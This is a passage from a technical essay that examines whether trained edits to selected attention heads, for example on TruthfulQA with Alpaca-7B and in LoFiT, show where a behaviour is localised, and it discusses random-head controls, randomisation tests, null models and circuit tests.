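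The kind of training also affects whether location matters. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained a tiny fraction of the entries in a LoRA, either picked at random or chosen by how strongly and consistently the training data pushed on them. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on example answers, its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 61.6% with random entries and to about 62% with chosen ones. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 9.5% to only 9.8% with random entries, but to 64.2% with chosen ones.

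Their explanation is that training on example answers changes the weights in much the same direction at every step, so the changes add up in whichever weights are being trained. Under reinforcement learning, the changes mostly cancel out, except in a few weights. IPO on fixed pairs of answers seems closer to the first case, although Sehanobish and Lovering didn't test it. Wang and Veitch might therefore have found a larger gap between selected and random heads with a noisier training signal. That gap would show where training with that signal can find a good edit, but good edits could also exist at other heads.

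Two edits with equally low loss may also produce different text. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that if a model can give answers that never appear in the data, infinitely many models can fit the preferences perfectly. TruthfulQA lists about seven answers per question, and a language model can write countless others. Wang and Veitch were right to judge the edits by what the model wrote, but they hadn't directly optimised the edits for that.

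### One model, one behaviour, one dataset

All of these results come from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and a single benchmark, TruthfulQA. The edits were trained on some of its questions and tested on others of the same kind, most of which are built around popular misconceptions. An edit could therefore score well by making the model less likely to endorse anything that sounds like folklore.

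The selected heads could still be special if edits to them carry over to new kinds of question and edits to random heads don't. That would be stronger evidence that the selected heads are involved in truthfulness in general. Li and colleagues tested their edit on other benchmarks without retuning it, and it raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which uses real search queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Wang and Veitch report no such test for trained edits.

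The judges are another weak point. Li and colleagues compared their judges' ratings with human ratings and found that the judges slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness. They saw no sign that the judges favoured any method, because their edit didn't change the style of the answers much. A trained edit can change style more freely, and might produce phrasings that a judge tends to mark as true.

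Some evidence suggests that narrow edits work for other behaviours too. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) compares a rank-1 LoRA on one matrix in one layer with a rank-32 LoRA on every layer. The rank-1 LoRA did as well at making a model choose risky options (both scored 1.00) and slightly better at making it write insecure code (0.85 against 0.82). It did worse on two versions of a game where the model has to get someone to say a particular word (0.66 against 0.72, and 0.56 against 0.68). The rank-1 scores are for the best single layer, so they don't show how a random layer would do.

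It is less certain that random heads match selected ones in general. LoFiT, another method that trains small edits at chosen heads, did better with selected heads than with random ones.

### A single-head edit reads from the whole layer

The strength of the trained edit, a·o, raises a problem for the single-head result. Wang and Veitch set b to zero outside the chosen heads but leave a unrestricted, and the vector o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer (4,096 numbers). An edit to one head therefore changes only that head's output, but the strength of the change depends on the outputs of every head in the layer.

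Training sets 4,224 numbers for a single-head edit, 4,096 in a and only 128 in b. The edit at a random head could use information about truth from a neighbouring head whose probe is very accurate. Sixteen random heads fall in about 13 different layers on average, so an edit to them reads from more than 400 heads.

The selected heads could therefore still hold the information about truth, and a random head could merely be a convenient place to write the result. The usual inference from where an edit works to where the information is would still fail, because an edit can work at a random head. But this possibility weakens the claim that a single head with a poor probe is enough by itself.

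Wang and Veitch say in a footnote that they could have used a constant strength instead, but kept the extra flexibility to get closer to the best possible edit. Either using a constant strength or restricting *a* to the chosen heads would have made the single-head result much cleaner.

Other evidence suggests that a constant edit might do fairly well. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 LoRAs on single layers of Gemma 3 12B, so each edit could push in many directions. In most of their tasks, the edit pushed along nearly the same line at every token they checked, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they extracted that direction and added it at a constant strength, it still produced much of the trained behaviour, though less reliably than the LoRA. They edited MLPs and studied other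 behaviours, so this only hints at what would happen with truthfulness and attention heads.

### Whether training finds a mechanism or builds one

A trained edit can't be supplying the facts itself. Wang and Veitch kept 327 questions out of training, and the edit's few thousand numbers, fitted to other questions, couldn't contain the answers to these. The knowledge must already have been in the model, and the edit must have made the model more likely to use it. The edit may have done this through the mechanism that normally makes the model truthful, or by creating a new way of reaching the same answers.

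Wang, Engels and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether training picks out concepts a model already has. They trained Gemma to make safe choices, and the direction the LoRA learned lined up with words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages. This suggests that training had found an existing concept, which is how they explain their results. In other tasks they taught the model facts about a codename, such as "City 12345", that stood for a real city. The obvious edit is to add the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the codename. That edit also worked in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from it. In a similar task with codenamed functions, training again from a different random start gave yet another direction.

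If many directions produce the same behaviour, finding one doesn't show which, if any, the model normally uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect many such directions. Many small changes to a layer's activations have almost no effect on the output, so adding any of them to a working steering vector gives a different vector that works equally well. A researcher who sees only the outputs can't tell these vectors apart.

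A rough calculation shows how this could help random heads. One head can write in only 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Suppose that a certain direction in the stream makes the model truthful, and that the head's 128 dimensions are oriented at random. The closest vector that the head can write will have a cosine of about √(128/4,096), or 0.18, with that direction. Making the vector about 5.7 times as long gives the full push in the right direction, along with a lot of movement in other directions. If later layers mostly ignore the rest, the edit will work, even if the head never writes anything like it in normal use. (Real heads aren't oriented at random, and some of the extra movement will do harm, which may be why most of the single heads failed.)

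Researchers can tell a model's own mechanism from a substitute by checking what later computations do with the edited value. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal value for the current state, without changing the text, and checked which state it predicted next. If the model uses that value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the prediction changed to match, so the edit wasn't simply forcing a particular answer.

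Shih and colleagues then tried a steering vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads. It produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation space where they had found the state, so the two edits, made at the same place in the model, changed the activations in mostly different ways. This shows that similar answers are poor evidence of the same computation. It doesn't prove that the computations differed, because later layers might turn the steering vector into the right internal state.

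There is no equally clear test for truthfulness, because nobody knows exactly how a model would use an internal judgement that something is false. A researcher could at least check whether an edit that makes the model's answers truthful also changes related behaviour, such as how it rates statements written by someone else. An edit that changed only the style of the answers would probably fail this check.

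### Which meanings of "located" survive

Control survives easily, and a developer who wants nothing more can choose among many heads on grounds of cost or side effects.

The selected heads are not the only ones that can be edited to produce truthful answers, at least in this model and with edits that can read the whole layer. Trained edits provide little evidence about sufficiency, because training can give the heads values they never take naturally. They provide no evidence about necessity, since Wang and Veitch removed no heads, so the selected heads could still be necessary for ordinary truthful answers. They also provide no evidence about where the behaviour is stored, because they leave the model's original weights unchanged.

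Wang and Veitch conclude more broadly that edits alone can't provide evidence for localisation, whatever the behaviour or search method. This one example shows that a researcher can't assume random heads will do worse, though it can't show that they will do as well for every behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that a successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary or the best one.

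Researchers still draw the inference, as Sun and colleagues did for both safety and truthfulness, because their best safety edits were concentrated in a few heads, mostly in later layers. Each edit is a rank-1 change to a head's weights, much like Wang and Veitch's, but it is calculated with a formula rather than learned through training. Heads that the formula didn't select might still have good edits.

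## Comparing selected heads with random heads

When Wang and Veitch switched from rule-of-thumb edits to trained ones, random heads that had looked useless often worked as well as the selected ones. The result of a comparison with random heads can therefore depend on how the researcher sets it up, and it is easy to choose a setup in which the selected heads will almost certainly do better.

### Building a fair control

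A random-head control applies the same edit, tuned with the same effort, to randomly drawn heads. The random sets need to be as large as the selected set, because editing more heads can change the model's behaviour more, and they should come from similar layers. Suppose a search picks 16 heads in the middle layers of a model, and edits in the first few layers tend to garble the text. Heads drawn from the whole model will then do worse than the selected ones, even if any 16 heads from the middle layers would have done equally well.

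A layer-matched draw deals with this by taking as many random heads from each layer as the selected set has there. A band-matched draw takes heads from the same range of layers but ignores the counts. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) used both controls on audio language models, which answer questions about recordings. Six people spoke in turn in each recording, and making 100 selected heads attend to one speaker's words got a model to describe that speaker on more than 90% of trials. On the one model tested with both controls at that size, both band-matched sets did better than eight of the ten layer-matched sets, so the choice of control affected how much the selected heads stood out from random ones.

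The researcher must also decide whether a random set may contain selected heads. With 16 heads out of 1,024 this hardly matters, because two such sets share 0.25 heads on average. It matters much more for large sets. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that steering a random half of all heads worked much worse than steering the selected heads. But a random half contains about half of the selected heads, so steering it partly repeats the original edit. Steering only unselected heads did worse still, and in some settings worse than no steering.

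Equal effort means editing each random set of heads separately and searching for a good learning rate and edit strength for each one. If a researcher tries ten learning rates on the selected heads and reuses the best one on the random sets, part of the difference in results will come from tuning rather than the choice of heads. Keeping the best of several training runs for the selected heads, but running each random set only once, also biases the comparison.

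The final comparison should use data that played no part in choosing the heads or tuning the edits. Otherwise the selected heads have an advantage over random sets, because the search may have picked them for quirks of the test questions. Das chose heads using the first 50 recordings and took the main measurements on others. On one model, repeating the search on new recordings recovered 94 of the top 100 heads. The ranking was therefore stable on that model, but this doesn't show that the selected heads are better than others.

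Random heads are also a fairly weak baseline if many heads have little effect on any task. The selected heads might outperform them only because they are influential in general. A stricter test compares the selected heads with those that the same search selects for a different task. If editing either set works equally well, the search has found heads that are good to edit but not specific to the behaviour.

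### One random set is not enough

Random sets of heads can differ greatly in their effect. On one of Das's models, five layer-matched random sets steered the description to the chosen speaker on between 0.8% and 65.0% of trials. On another model, five sets differed by only 2.5 percentage points. A researcher who drew only one set from the first model could have reported either a very large or a modest advantage for the selected heads.

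The usual error bars don't show how much the score depends on which random heads were drawn. A bootstrap over test items measures how much the score depends on the recordings by redrawing them many times, but it keeps the heads fixed. It can therefore give a narrow interval around the score of one very unlucky set of heads.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) found the same problem in a model that handles images and text. They showed the model four pictures in a grid and made 100 heads attend to one picture. Their score was the probability of the correct answer when the heads attended to the right picture, minus that probability when the heads attended to a wrong one. Twelve versions of a head search produced sets that scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Individual layer-matched random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84, and none of the twelve selected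 sets did significantly better than its own random sets. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used only one random set for comparison.

These edits were extremely strong, though. They forced each head to put almost all its attention on one picture, which the head would rarely do by itself. In a pilot with weaker edits, several of the selected sets seemed to do better than random ones, so the failure may be due more to the strength of the edits than to the choice of heads.

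In some recent experiments, steering selected heads worked better than steering random ones. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that steering 1, 7 or 12 selected heads, depending on the model, improved answers about where objects are relative to each other. Steering the same number of random heads didn't reproduce the gains, and the results varied a lot between runs.

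### What a given number of draws can show

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a simple randomisation test for claims about neural networks. For random-head controls it becomes:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) ÷ (number of random sets + 1)

If the selected heads are no different from randomly chosen ones, the selected set is effectively one more random draw. With B random sets, it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so it has a 1 in B + 1 chance of ranking first by luck. The p-value therefore cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1).

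Wang and Veitch drew 16 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/17, or about 0.059. Even if the selected heads beat every random set by a wide margin, the test can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

A researcher who tests several selected sets needs more draws, because one of them may come first by luck. Kadir and Sonntag tested twelve and used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. To get below 0.05 after multiplying by 12, a set has to beat at least 240 random ones. They drew 250 for their two most promising sets, which gives a corrected minimum of 12/251, or 0.048. (Both sets reached it, but on a test of what happens when the heads can't see the image, not on steering.)

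A selected set of heads could beat 1,000 random sets by only half a percentage point and still get a p-value of 0.001. This would be strong evidence of a difference too small to matter, so researchers should also report the size of the gap and the spread of the random results.

The spread also shows how often an edit at unremarkable heads succeeds. If 12 of 20 random sets work as well as the selected heads, that chance is roughly 60%, and the likelihood ratio for a success at the selected heads can't be much above 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.7. The four-step argument for localisation was missing this number.

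### LoFiT, where the choice of heads mattered

The main evidence that selected heads do better even with trained edits comes from Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*. Their method, LoFiT, has two steps. It first trains a vector of scaling factors, A_h, for every head in the model, and multiplies each number in the head's output by its own factor:

o_h → (1 + A_h) ⊙ o_h

A penalty on large factors pushes most of them towards zero. The method keeps the heads whose factors are largest overall and throws the factors away. It then trains a fixed vector, v_h, for each of the heads it kept:

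o_h → o_h + v_h

The same vector goes in at every token, whatever the text. All the model's original weights stay as they were.

Yin and colleagues edited about 3% of the heads in three models: 16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B. They used TruthfulQA and two reasoning tasks, MQuAKE, where the model has to reason from a made-up change to the facts, and CLUTRR, where it has to work out how two people in a story are related. They repeated the second step with heads chosen in other ways, including at random and, as in inference-time intervention, by the accuracy of a probe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

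| Model and task | No edit | Random heads | Probe-selected heads | LoFiT's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemma-7B, MQuAKE | 23.3 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemma-7B, CLUTRR | 60.2 | 86.0 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2-7B, TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-7B, MQuAKE | 18.9 | 71.9 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2-7B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
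| Llama 2-13B, TruthfulQA | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| Llama 2-13B, MQuAKE | 25.4 | 67.1 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama 2-13B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 89.7 |
| Average | 38.5 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 73.4 |

The heads LoFiT selected did better than random heads in eight of the nine comparisons, by as much as 11.5 points on TruthfulQA with Llama 2-7B. This is decent evidence that heads aren't interchangeable, at least for this kind of edit. But random heads did slightly better than LoFiT's on CLUTRR with the largest model, and they did better than the probe-selected heads on CLUTRR with all three models.

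On average, training an edit at LoFiT's heads raised accuracy by 34.9 points, and training one at random heads raised it by 31.0, nearly nine tenths as much. Someone who tested only one random set would have seen accuracy almost double and might well have concluded that the behaviour was located in those heads.

The comparison also gives only one figure for random heads in each row, with no range. Given Das's results, it is hard to know how far to trust a single row, although the consistency across rows helps.

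Differences between layers probably don't explain LoFiT's advantage. Yin and colleagues also tried drawing the same number of random heads from every layer, and drawing more from the layers that seemed important. Both did worse than drawing random heads from the whole model. Editing whole layers chosen by a probe also did worse. On TruthfulQA with Llama 2-13B, this method scored 31.5%, barely above the unedited model and far below random heads. Concentrating all the edits in one or two layers seems to hurt performance, which is another reason to spread control heads across layers in the same way as the selected heads.

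### Heads chosen for another task

Yin and colleagues then trained each task's edits at the heads LoFiT had selected for a different task. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, the task's own heads did better in all three models. On TruthfulQA, using another task's heads lowered the score by up to 10 points, and with Llama 2-13B those heads could do worse than random ones. On CLUTRR, it made little difference which task the heads came from, perhaps because the task is easy enough that edits work in many places.

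This result counts against the idea that LoFiT only finds heads that are good to edit for any purpose. If it did, heads borrowed from another task should have comfortably beaten random ones. But the result doesn't fully separate the effect of heads from the effect of layers. The heads for different tasks clustered in different parts of the Llama models, so a borrowed set might do badly only because it comes from the wrong layers. A layer-matched random set for each task would show whether this is the reason, but the schemes Yin and colleagues used to draw random heads only approximate one.

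LoFiT selects heads by how much training rescales them, so it looks for good places to intervene. Even if the advantage comes from the heads themselves, the results are evidence that editing those heads can control the model's behaviour, but they don't show that the model needs those heads to produce it.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Wang and Veitch found that trained edits at random heads often matched those at selected heads, while Yin and colleagues found a gap between the two. Both groups trained their edits for TruthfulQA on pairs of true and false answers, but at least three differences between the studies might explain why their results disagree.

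LoFiT's vector is constant, whereas the strength of Wang and Veitch's edits could depend on information from every head in the layer. A constant vector doesn't use that information, so its effect depends more on which head it is added to.

The two studies also used different scores. Yin and colleagues compared head sets on multiple-choice questions, where the model scores a point if it assigns the one correct answer a higher probability than each false one. They also had a language model rate written answers, but only for LoFiT's own heads. Wang and Veitch relied mainly on written answers, though their selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

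Alpaca-7B had already been trained to follow instructions, while Yin and colleagues mostly used models without that training. They also edited more heads and trained on fewer questions.

The conflict is smaller than the headline results suggest. Wang and Veitch selected heads with probes, so the table's probe-selected column should be compared with its random column. On TruthfulQA, the gap between them is 1.5 points for Gemma-7B and 2.2 for Llama 2-13B. For a score of about 55% on some 800 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of around 1.7 points. Neither gap is therefore strong evidence of a difference, and both are consistent with the "slightly better" multiple-choice scores in Wang and Veitch. Only Llama 2-7B shows a large gap, 10.5 points. That model is closely related to Alpaca-7B, so the difference between models is a weak explanation for the gap. A single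 draw of random heads that happened to perform badly might explain it.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying one thing at a time. It would train three kinds of edit: a constant vector, a vector whose strength depends only on the edited heads, and a vector whose strength depends on the whole layer. It would train each kind at the probe-selected heads, at LoFiT's heads and at 20 layer-matched random sets of heads, in both Alpaca-7B and Llama 2-7B. Each of the 132 training runs would adjust only a tiny share of the model's parameters. The experiment would then score every edit on both multiple-choice and written answers, which needs no extra training.

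If constant vectors are the reason for the gap, the selected heads should beat random heads on both scores when the edit uses those vectors, and lose that advantage when the edit takes the whole layer as input. If the scoring is the reason, the selected heads should do better on multiple choice with every kind of edit, but not on written answers with any of them. A gap that appears in Llama 2-7B but not in Alpaca-7B, whatever the edit and the score, would suggest that the difference between the models is the reason. If the scores of the 20 random sets are spread over 10 or 15 points, the original disagreement may have been mostly luck.

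### Randomising the network instead of the heads

Comparing the selected heads with random ones shows whether the selected heads are better than others in the same model. It can't show whether the search would have found equally impressive heads in a model that had learned nothing, which is the problem *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is about. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Regions of its brain seemed to respond because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

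The equivalent for a neural network is to run the whole analysis again on a null model, a version of the network that lacks whatever the researcher claims to have found. The formula for p stays the same, except that each draw is now a null model instead of a set of heads. There are several ways to build one:

- Replacing all the weights with random ones tests whether the result depends on training at all.
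- Randomising the layers but keeping the vectors that represent each word tests whether the information was already in the words.
- Shuffling the labels, so that "true" and "false" no longer match the answers, tests whether the method can find a pattern in anything.
- Using an earlier checkpoint from training tests whether the result needed the rest of the training.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did far better than chance at every layer, but no layer gave significantly better results than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A review's words are strong evidence of its verdict, and random layers preserve enough of that information for a probe to detect. When the probes classified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did better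 than the random networks.

In a third experiment, which used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations, training did add something. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the gap was clear by the last few layers.

Researchers who rank heads by probe accuracy usually compare the probes with chance. Chance can be too low a baseline, because a head may score well just by passing on information from the words. This criticism applies less to Li and colleagues' probes, since many heads scored no better than chance, so the information was not available everywhere. A comparison with a network with random weights would still have been useful. For the editing step, random heads in the trained model are a better control than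 a random network, which writes gibberish and so has no truthfulness to improve.

### Testing whole circuits

Researchers can apply the same approach to a circuit, which specifies the connections between parts as well as the parts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning that researchers had built the model so that they knew its circuit in advance. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of some code. Of the two circuits from GPT-2 Small, one identifies which of two named people receives something, and the other completes a range of years with a later year.

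| Test | The circuit passes if | Passed, out of the four from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | on a random example, it is about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round | None |
| Independence | after its removal, what is left of the model performs in a way unrelated to the full model's performance | Induction |
| Minimality | each of its connections matters more than most connections added at random | Induction, docstring |

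Both synthetic circuits passed every test, and both GPT-2 Small circuits failed them all. The passes suggest that the tests aren't impossibly strict. Passing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant problem, and a test with too little data will miss problems. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss them.

A circuit can fail all three tests and still be much better than an arbitrary piece of the model. Shi and colleagues therefore added two flexible tests that compare the circuit with 100 random circuits. One measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's performance, and the other measures how much removing the circuit damages that performance. To pass, a circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100, which is enough to conclude that it beats more than 90% of random circuits in general.

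Showing that the selected set belongs in the top tenth of random sets is harder than passing the randomisation test, which checks only whether the set could be an ordinary draw. Beating all 16 random sets wouldn't be enough, since a set exactly at the 90% mark would do that 18.5% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The selected set would have to beat 29 out of 29 to bring that chance below 5%.

The two circuits from GPT-2 Small reproduced the model's performance better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. The other two circuits from trained models beat random circuits containing 30% of the connections. Shi and colleagues conclude that real circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

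The result of the removal test also depends on where the random circuits are drawn from. When they contained only connections outside the proposed circuit, removing the proposed circuit did significantly more damage than removing a random one in all four cases. When they could include connections from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed. The proposed circuits also included unnecessary connections. Removing about half the connections from the circuit for years, or about a fifth from the one for names, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

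### Random edits that don't test location

Some experiments include random edits that test only the direction of the edit, although they look like a test of location. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent change a small number of weights in a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The agent aimed to make the model's solutions to differential equations match reference answers more closely, as measured by BLEU, a text-overlap score. It edited MLP weights and word vectors, not attention heads, but the logic of the control is the same.

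In its first run, the agent trained an edit to 64 columns of MLP weights in two layers, which raised the score on second-order equations from 0.461 to 0.590. Koltcov and colleagues then made random edits of the same size to random columns in the same layers, and the score stayed between 0.463 and 0.468. A random edit to the agent's columns gave 0.457. They conclude that the effect came from the direction the agent had found rather than from the choice of columns.

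The first half of that conclusion is well supported, and it matches what Li and colleagues found when they pushed their selected heads in random directions. The second half can't be judged without trying trained edits in the random columns, which got only random ones. As a test of location, this control has the same weakness as the rule-of-thumb comparison, in that the other places do worse because they get worse edits.

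The agent's other runs are more informative about location, though unintentionally. Its second run changed just two rows of the matrix of word vectors and reached 0.571, and its third changed 85 columns in the last layer and reached 0.551. Edits in three quite different places gave similar gains, which is evidence against any one of them being unique.

All three edits worked by changing how the model wrote its formulas, such as where it put curly brackets, and didn't raise the share of correct solutions to these equations. Comparison with random edits can't show whether an edit improved the notation or the mathematics, because a random edit improves neither. Koltcov and colleagues found out only by checking the solutions separately.

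A second task, in which the model had to name the emotion in a short comment, had a better control for this kind of mistake. The original model often answered with a word that wasn't on the list, so an edit might have helped simply by making it choose from the list. The control was a simpler edit that did only this. With it, the model used a listed word every time but scored only 0.101 on new comments, compared with 0.100 for the original model and 0.415 with the agent's full edit. A similar control for truthfulness would be to train an edit to copy the style of truthful answers without their content, and to measure how much of the improvement remains.

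## How the number of edited heads changes the inference

Researchers sometimes defend a localisation claim by pointing out how small the edit was. As Wang and Veitch spell it out, the argument is that if an extremely constrained edit controls the behaviour about as well as any edit could, the behaviour must be located at that spot. The argument has some force, because it would be unsurprising if editing half of a model's heads could make it do almost anything, while success with a single head seems like a discovery. But it only works if the same kind of edit usually fails at ordinary heads, and if "small" means that the edit touches few parts of the model.

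### Four ways for an edit to be small

An edit can be small in how many places it writes to, how many trained parameters it has, how far it moves each activation or weight, or how many alternatives researchers tried before reporting it. It can easily be small in one of these ways and large in the others.

Wang and Veitch's single-head edit writes to one head out of 1,024, but training sets 4,224 numbers for it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, instead added a tiny random number to every weight in a model and found that some of these changes improved its scores on tasks such as maths, coding or chemistry. Training sets none of these numbers, but the edit writes to the whole model. The search is also large, since their full method tries 5,000 random changes, keeps the 50 that score best and takes a majority vote among the answers of the 50 resulting models.

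A small change can also have large effects later in the text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on maths. On 120 problems from AIME, a hard school competition, the original model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Forcing the original model to begin with that word, with no other change, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's.

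Editing any head in a way that made "Alright" the most likely first word would presumably help about as much, but nobody would conclude from this that mathematical ability is located in that head.

The small size of an edit supports a localisation claim only if the edit changes few parts of the model. Training few parameters or changing each weight only slightly doesn't support the claim if the changes are spread across the whole model. Searching through many candidate edits also weakens the claim, even when the final edit changes only a few parts.

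### From one head to sixteen

Wang and Veitch's count of random single heads that were enough by themselves, 5 out of 24, also shows how little a success with 16 heads can prove. (The calculation that follows isn't in their paper.)

Five out of 24 is 21%. With so few draws, the true share of heads that work alone could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 40%, which is the 95% confidence interval. If that share is p, the chance that k randomly drawn heads include at least one that works is

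1 − (1 − p)^k

The best edit to a set of heads is at least as good as the best edit to any one of them, because it can leave the others unchanged. So the chance that a random set of k heads can be edited successfully is roughly the chance that it contains at least one head that can be edited successfully alone. If researchers name k heads in advance and then edit them successfully, the likelihood ratio for the claim that the behaviour is located there is at most 1 divided by this chance, because the probability of success is at most 1 even if the claim is true.

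| Heads edited | Chance a random set works, if p = 21% | Largest likelihood ratio | Chance, if p = 9% | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 4.8 | 9% | 10.8 |
| 2 | 37% | 2.7 | 18% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 61% | 1.6 | 32% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 85% | 1.2 | 54% | 1.9 |
| 16 | 98% | 1.02 | 79% | 1.3 |

Editing 16 heads would almost certainly succeed whether or not those heads had a special role, so a researcher who thought there was a 20% chance that they did should still put it at about 20% after the edit succeeds. Success with one named head is much better evidence, and could raise the probability from 20% to about 55%.

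Even then, the result would be evidence that the head is special in some way, not that it is the only one. If 21% of heads work when edited alone, Alpaca-7B has about 210 such heads, or about 95 at the lower end of the interval.

The calculation assumes independent draws, which is reasonable when the heads come from the whole model. It could be badly wrong for 16 heads from the same layer, because heads that work may be concentrated in some layers and absent from others. It also assumes that training finds a good edit wherever one exists. Wang and Veitch found that random sets of 16 were "often" as good as the selected heads, which seems to mean less than 98% of the time. Perhaps training sometimes missed a good edit, or the true share of heads that work is closer to 9%.

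The 21% also comes from only one kind of edit, whose strength could depend on every head in the layer. With a more restricted edit, p might be only 2%. A random set of 16 heads would then work about 28% of the time, and success at 16 named heads could have a likelihood ratio of up to 3.6. Sixteen heads are therefore too many for an edit that works at a fifth of all heads, but not for every edit. A researcher can find out whether an edit works that often only by trying it on single heads chosen at random.

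### What the search adds

A ratio of 4.8 applies only if the researcher named the head before trying any edits, not if a team tries one head after another and reports the first that works. If 21% of heads work, 24 attempts will find at least one 99.6% of the time. If only 1% work, 24 attempts will succeed 21% of the time, but trying all 1,024 heads is still almost certain to find one. The team could then truthfully report that an edit to a single head controls the behaviour, but this would be hardly any evidence that the head was special, because such a long search was almost certain to succeed.

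We can measure this freedom in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick out one option. Choosing one head from 1,024 takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Choosing 16 takes about 116 bits, even though 16 heads are a small part of the model. Choosing 48, as Li and colleagues did for inference-time intervention, takes about 275 bits.

A search with that much freedom can pick heads that suit the accidents of particular questions. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a limit on how misleading a score can be when researchers chose the model using the same questions. Their result is about fine-tuned models, but the reasoning applies to any choice that takes a known number of bits. Leaving out the randomness in the model's own answers, a simple version is

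true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √((b ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2m)

Here b is the number of bits of choice and m is the number of questions. The inequality holds with 95% confidence. With 400 questions and no choice, true accuracy could be about 6 points lower than the measured score. Using those questions to choose one head widens the margin to 11 points, and using them to choose 16 widens it to 32, about as large as the improvement Li and colleagues reported for Alpaca.

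This is a worst case, and a search that ranks heads by probe accuracy will usually overstate the effect by much less, because it never compares all the possible sets. But the formula above counts only the choice of heads. Training an edit also fits the edit's values, and 4,224 numbers stored at 16 bits each come to about 68,000 bits, so scores on the training questions then guarantee almost nothing about the effect on new questions.

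Testing on held-out questions solves this problem. Zhu and colleagues show that if the choice is independent of the test data, the term for bits disappears, leaving only the ordinary uncertainty from a limited number of questions. In the example, that brings the margin back to 6 points, however many heads the team searched.

A held-out test shows that the edit works, but it can't show that editing other heads would work less well, because a good edit to a random head will also work on new questions.

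### TinyLoRA

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) made perhaps the most striking small edit. They trained 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, after which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, which breaks the matrix into separate directions and gives each one a strength. TinyLoRA keeps the strongest few (two in the main experiments) and changes how they combine:

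W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the directions and strengths taken from the original matrix W. Each P is a small random matrix that stays fixed, and training sets only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Many matrices can share the same v to reduce the number of trained values further.

An ordinary LoRA requires training thousands of numbers per matrix, even at rank 1. Here one trained number can change nearly every entry of a matrix, because the fixed parts of the formula spread its effect.

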